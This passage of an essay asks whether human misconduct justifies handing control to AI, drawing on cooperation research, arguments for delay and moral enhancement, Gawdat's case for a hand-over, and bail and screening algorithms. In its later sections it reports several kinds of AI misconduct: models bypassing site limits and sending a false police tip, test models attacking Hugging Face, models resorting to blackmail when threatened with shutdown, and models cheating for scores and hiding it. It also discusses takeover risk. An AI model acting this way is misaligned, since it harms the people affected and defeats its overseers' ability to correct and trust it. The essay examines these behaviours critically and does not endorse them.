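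The United States and China agreed on even less. In September they arranged regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. The channel could still help if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, because the two governments would need to establish quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

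Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a briefing but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

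Promises can increase cooperation even when nobody enforces them. In experiments by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), players who could talk to each other but not enforce their promises cooperated much more than players who could not talk. Talk should help most when both sides would prefer to be careful and only doubt each other, as A and B do. It is much less useful against a rival who wants to win alone, and nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can tell which kind of rival each of them is. With no inspections, *v* is close to zero between the two countries, and each government would have to trust the other a great deal before it held back.

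### Cooperation against outsiders

People who are good at cooperating may cooperate against others. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated small groups of early humans who sometimes fought each other. Generosity towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders rarely spread separately, but they could spread together because groups that had both won wars. A simulation cannot show that this happened, but evidence from modern wars is consistent with it. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies from several countries and found that people who had lived through wartime violence tended to become more cooperative, mainly towards members of their own group.

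A race between countries could therefore bring out people's best qualities and still be dangerous. Engineers who work nights for each other and their country are cooperating, but they may be less willing to ask whether their project is safe. Bessent defended the agreement with China and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The more a government unites its citizens around such a threat, the harder it may be to explain why it is letting foreign inspectors in.

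Cooperation between companies can also harm everyone else. If the biggest developers agree on how fast to develop AI, they can use the same meetings to keep out newcomers or keep prices up, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. Ostrom's conditions suggest a remedy, which is to let the people affected help make the rules and see what the monitors find.

### When people no longer need each other's work

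The other objection is that cooperation may fade once AI does most of the work. In Nowak's formula, a favour that loses the giver 2 points and gains the recipient 6 requires a one-in-three chance of meeting again. If a machine can already provide half of that benefit, the favour is worth only 3, and the chance has to be two in three. If the machine provides all of it, nobody has a selfish reason to do the favour. In Tomasello's theory, people learned to care about each other because they needed partners to get food. If so, they may care less about people whose work they no longer need. The danger is greatest for people who also own nothing that others want.

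The change would probably be slow. Norms can outlast the conditions that produced them by generations. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that Africans whose ancestors had suffered most from the slave trade still trusted their neighbours and relatives less, more than a century after it ended. If distrust can last that long, habits of fairness might too. Besides work, people also need each other for things such as friendship, protection and votes, and many help sick or elderly relatives who can do little in return.

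But these bonds are strongest among people who know each other. Trade gives people a reason to deal fairly with strangers, and Henrich's results suggest that they may learn fairness partly by trading. People who get most of what they need from machines would have less practice at this. They might remain good friends and neighbours while caring less about people in the next town. Governments could give them other reasons to meet strangers, through schools, juries or civilian service, but would have to choose to do this before people lost the habit of dealing fairly with them.

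## Does human misconduct justify giving AI control sooner?

People who accept the bad-behaviour argument disagree about what to do. Some want to slow the transition down, some want to improve people or institutions first, and Gawdat wants AI to take over from the people in charge. Each conclusion needs premises beyond the argument itself.

### Slowing the transition down

The case for delay is roughly this:

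1. People will misuse AI and neglect those who lose from it, unless laws, courts and public services prevent this.
2. AI is advancing faster than societies can build these protections.
3. A slower transition would give societies time to build them, and would prevent more harm than it caused.

Conclusion: companies and governments should slow the transition until the protections exist.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay in which he proposed resident evaluators, comes close to this argument. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But his reasons are mostly technical. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and AI agents have attacked computer systems that nobody asked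 them to attack. He adds that society needs time to debate how people use AI, but an extra year or two would help safety teams far more than parliaments. The European Union took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law.

Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if slower AI means slower medicine, other people will also die before cures for their diseases arrive.

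The people who would have to slow AI down are the ones whose conduct is in doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Governments were less willing to slow down than the companies were. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

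Still, delay does not require anyone to become a better person, because rivals who distrust each other can both hold back if inspectors would catch a cheat in time. The weakest point in the argument for waiting until institutions are ready is that a government could always decide they were not ready yet. Legislators could avoid this by naming the conditions in advance, such as unemployment benefits for people who have never had a job, or a legal right for outside evaluators to enter AI companies.

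### Improving people first

Another conclusion is that people themselves need to change:

1. People's moral psychology suits a way of life that has disappeared.
2. Technology keeps increasing the harm that people with this psychology can do.
3. Scientists can find safe ways to improve it, and people will use them in time.

Conclusion: humanity should improve people morally before giving them much more power.

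The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make this case in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), which is mainly about climate change and weapons of mass destruction. They argue that for most of human history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could do little to affect anyone far away. Evolution therefore gave people strong feelings for relatives and friends, little concern for strangers or the distant future, and a sense of responsibility mainly for harm they cause directly. A driver who runs over a child feels terrible guilt but feels almost none about damaging the climate, because millions of others contribute to the damage and the victims are far away or not yet born.

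Persson and Savulescu add that it is much easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save several lives. One reason is that a healthy body or a working society depends on many things going right at once, so there are more ways to wreck it than to improve it. Technology increases our power to do both, but the power to harm remains greater. They fear that somebody will eventually make worthwhile life on earth permanently impossible. They also doubt that democracies will prevent this, because voters have the same narrow sympathies.

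Their remedy is moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. Education is part of it, but they think that more than two thousand years of moral teaching have improved people far less than science has increased their power, so they also want research into drugs and genetic changes. As evidence that biology affects the sense of justice, they cite a Swedish study in which identical twins reacted more similarly to unfair offers of money than non-identical twins did.

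In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris replies that people need what Milton called the freedom to fall. He thinks that someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that preventing wrongdoing would not justify losing this freedom. He also believes that people improve morally by reasoning better, and that altering their emotions directly is too crude. A drug that made everyone less aggressive would also weaken someone defending a child from an attacker.

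Persson and Savulescu answer that a morally enhanced person would be as free as a naturally kind person, who could be cruel but doesn't want to be. They also imagine a "God Machine" that reads everybody's thoughts and changes them whenever someone is about to commit a terrible crime. They accept that the machine would take away the freedom to commit such crimes, but argue that this might be worth the lives it saved. Because the machine has final authority over the worst human acts, the example is already a limited hand-over of power. The example also assumes that the machine's builders were honest and made no mistakes.

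The practical objections are more serious than the one about freedom. A well-known experiment from 2005 found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people trust strangers with more money, but a larger replication in 2020, whose team included one of the original researchers, did not confirm this. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, an effect that would be harmful in an arms race. Persson and Savulescu admit that the research has hardly begun, and that the people who need enhancement are the ones who would have to use it wisely. AI will probably advance too quickly for such enhancement to be ready in time.

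Improving institutions is more promising than altering people's brains because it has worked before. Diplomats in New York almost stopped parking illegally once the city could take away their number plates. However, anyone who wants better institutions before AI gets more power is arguing for delay, and faces all the difficulties of that position.

### Gawdat's case for a hand-over

Gawdat expects his dystopia to end when people hand all control to AI. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, his "first dilemma" is an AI race that keeps accelerating because nobody can risk leaving it. His "second dilemma" is that leaders in this race will have to let AI make their decisions, since a leader who keeps people in charge will lose to one who does not. If China gives AI control of its weapons, he says, the United States will have to do the same. Gawdat calls this handover "our salvation",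 though many people consider it the moment of greatest danger. He thinks the period before it will be the worst, because superintelligent AI will still report to "stupid leaders". He wants AI to replace the "evil people at the top" because he does not believe the public will ever remove them.

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People do great harm while they are in control.
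2. AI systems in control would behave better than those people.
3. The people who build the systems would give them good aims.
4. If the hand-over went wrong, somebody could undo it.

Conclusion: people should hand over to AI as soon as they can.

Gawdat spends most of the interview on the harm people do. Even if he is completely right about that, the conclusion does not follow without the other three premises.

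The second dilemma cannot replace them. It is a forecast that leaders will hand over power to AI anyway, which is no reason to hurry them along. The forecast is not very reassuring either, because two governments that handed over power out of fear of each other would do it quickly, in secret, and with systems built mainly to win. Gawdat expects these systems to merge eventually into "one brain" that serves everybody, but he does not explain why they would.

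### Would AI systems behave better than people?

Gawdat argues from physics that AI would rule well. He says that things tend towards disorder, that intelligence creates order, and that more intelligent beings waste less. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives and people, so he concludes that a superintelligent AI would not do it.

This confuses how someone pursues a goal with the goal itself, since a poisoner can also avoid waste. Bartlett raised this problem by asking whether an efficient AI would want him to have children, since they would use up resources. Gawdat replied that life creates abundance through more life, but he agreed that AI would definitely stop people flying back and forth between London and California. Nobody in Gawdat's future could vote against that rule, though some readers may like it. He also trusts that any sufficiently intelligent system would, like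 the smartest people, recognise an order to shrink the human population as wrong, but the doctors at Auschwitz were intelligent and still took part in mass murder.

There are better reasons to hope that AI would behave well. An AI system has no relatives to enrich and no old age to fear, and developers can test it millions of times before relying on it, which nobody can do with a president. The results of such tests from late 2026 are mixed.

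Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. The company says the effects were minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases, a model that could not finish a task as instructed worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, apparently because it was making up sample content for a form. There is no sign of malice in these cases, but an official who ignores limits to get the job done is one of the dangers that a hand-over to AI is supposed to remove.

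In a more serious case, in July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested the models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That may help OpenAI in court, but a problem shared by every major laboratory weakens the case for putting such systems in charge.

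Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in such incidents acted of their own volition. It may well be right, but it also points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and a system that runs a power grid could cause a blackout without having a will of its own.

The most careful assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (see the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably correct, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's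 safeguards or training. They did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. Their main reason for accepting the "low" rating would not apply in a hand-over, because a system that can govern a country can do a great deal of damage.

### Do AI systems copy human misconduct?

If AI systems learn from people, a hand-over might only give power to a copy of the character that Gawdat wants to escape. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives a theory of how this could happen. Language models learn from laws, contracts, treaties, negotiations and everyday conversation. The anthropologist Alan Fiske sorted human dealings into four types: sharing as one group, deferring to rank, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. The paper describes blackmail as an extreme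 mixture of rank and trade, because one side has the power to impose terms and names a price for its silence. Ultimatums and unequal treaties are milder versions, and they are common in history books.

On this theory, models are helpful by default because most ordinary human dealings are friendly. Training them to be polite makes the friendly patterns more likely but does not delete the coercive ones. Those can take over when researchers put a model in a situation with conflicting goals or threaten to shut it down, which would explain why many models have resorted to blackmail in such tests. If this is right, an AI ruler would usually behave well but would behave worst in a crisis, when good conduct matters most.

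The theory is plausible, but Sornette and colleagues argue for it from existing findings and do not isolate the effect of human text. Human text also contains many condemnations of blackmail, which a model could learn from too. Models also do not simply behave like average people. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, they carried out instructions to cheat much more often than human assistants did.

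Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training language models and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, offers a different explanation. In lectures published with an introduction as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better.

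The remedy depends on which cause matters more. If models learn to cheat mainly from human text, developers could try to choose better texts, but if the scoring is the main cause, a model trained only on examples of good conduct would still cheat whenever that raised its score. Both may contribute, and nobody has measured how much each does.

Gawdat could say that he is comparing AI with tyrants, not with average people, and that a slightly dishonest machine would still be better than many rulers. That is true of some rulers. But people in power differ from one another, and a bad minister may have an honest deputy. If one model ran every ministry, every ministry would have the same fault at the same time.

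### Who would build the ruler?

The premise that AI's builders would give it good aims contradicts what Gawdat says about powerful people. In the interview, he says that people at the top lie constantly, that nobody can hold them to account, and that listeners should "follow the money" when a technology leader claims to serve humanity. Yet these leaders would decide what the AI learns, what it aims at, and when it is ready to govern. If they are as bad as he believes, they will build AI that serves them, and a hand-over could make their power permanent. There is much less reason to rush to replace leaders who are good enough to build a just ruler for the whole world.

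Gawdat thinks AI will eventually become intelligent enough to reject its makers' bad orders. But a system that can reject bad orders can also reject good ones, and people would find out which it rejects only after handing over power. He also hopes to teach AI what people really want, which is partly why he is building a start-up that helps people find and keep love. This would work only if AI took its values from people like Gawdat and ignored those of its owners.

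One of his own examples counts against his argument. He imagines an AI assistant that books him on British Airways instead of Emirates because somebody earns more from the sale, and says that if he had handed over control completely, he would never notice. Citizens would find it even harder to notice an AI government favouring somebody.

His other proposal is more promising. He would like an international AI project modelled on CERN, perhaps hosted by Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia. No single company or country would set its aims, which would reduce the conflict with his distrust of leaders. But rival governments would have to cooperate closely for years to build it, and if they could do that, they could also agree on limits for AI without giving up control.

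The evidence about AI developers gives little reason to trust them blindly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, as saying that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. Outsiders also have trouble checking. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that such access still depends on company policy. Some outside pressure is developing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the White House said in October that AI companies must notify anyone affected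 by such incidents. But such a rule restrains developers only while people still govern them.

### Could anyone undo a mistake?

Voters can dismiss a bad government, and a dictator's rule ends when he dies, if not before. A complete hand-over to AI has neither safeguard. Once an AI system has final authority, people can take control back only if the system lets them. The premise that somebody could undo a failed hand-over therefore holds only for partial hand-overs.

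Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a much easier situation, in which staff still monitor the models and can switch them off. The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. But if they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

A supporter of early hand-over can reply that people might also do something irreversible while they wait. This is the best argument for haste, and a simple calculation shows what it requires. Suppose that a hand-over today has a 50% chance of ending in permanent disaster, and that ten years of research would lower this to 20%. Suppose also that in each of those years people have a 0.5% chance of causing an equally permanent disaster themselves, such as a nuclear war or a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. The total risk of waiting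 ten years is then

1 − (0.995¹⁰ × 0.8) ≈ 24%,

which is less than half the risk of handing over now. Waiting would become the worse choice only if people ran a risk of more than about 4.6% every year.

These numbers are invented, although Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and easily as they could. Someone who accepts the bad-behaviour argument may think AI in the hands of bad leaders could push the yearly risk above 4.6%. Waiting would also be pointless if research made no progress. But bad leaders would be less dangerous if AI advanced more slowly, so someone who fears them has a reason to slow AI down before considering a hand-over.

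### Where delegation is justified

Even so, human misconduct and carelessness do harm every day, and it would be wrong for people to keep a decision for themselves where a machine demonstrably does better and people can still correct it.

Bail is a good example. American judges have to guess how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York cases and compared its choices with the judges'. They estimated that using it could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime, which in their study includes failing to appear in court. It could also have reduced the share of black and Hispanic people in jail. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Even so, tens of thousands of people may have been jailed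 unnecessarily, and a judge's right to decide alone does little to justify that.

The evidence from medicine is stronger because researchers have run randomised trials. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found that breast screening with AI support detected 244 cancers, while standard reading by two radiologists detected 203 in a group of the same size. False alarms were about equally common. Radiologists in the AI group still made the final decisions but had 44% fewer readings to do.

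In these examples, researchers could compare the system with the people it would help or replace, on an outcome that both sides accept. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no such test. From 2016, the government used software that divided people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment from anyone who seemed to have received too much in benefits. Many had earned irregular wages and owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people before abandoning the method in 2019. Victims could eventually win because courts still had authority over the software and the ministers who used it.

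Delegation is therefore easiest to defend where a mistake harms one person at a time, that person can appeal to a human, and enough staff still know how to do the work if the system fails. By this standard, an AI system could advise on bail or check tax returns for errors long before it could command an army. It could also take over some routine decisions for which officials now demand bribes, as long as an independent person checked who had set the rules.

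Even if each delegation to AI is good, together they can lead to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A parliament could guard against this by reviewing all the delegations together every few years and requiring some offices to practise working without AI.
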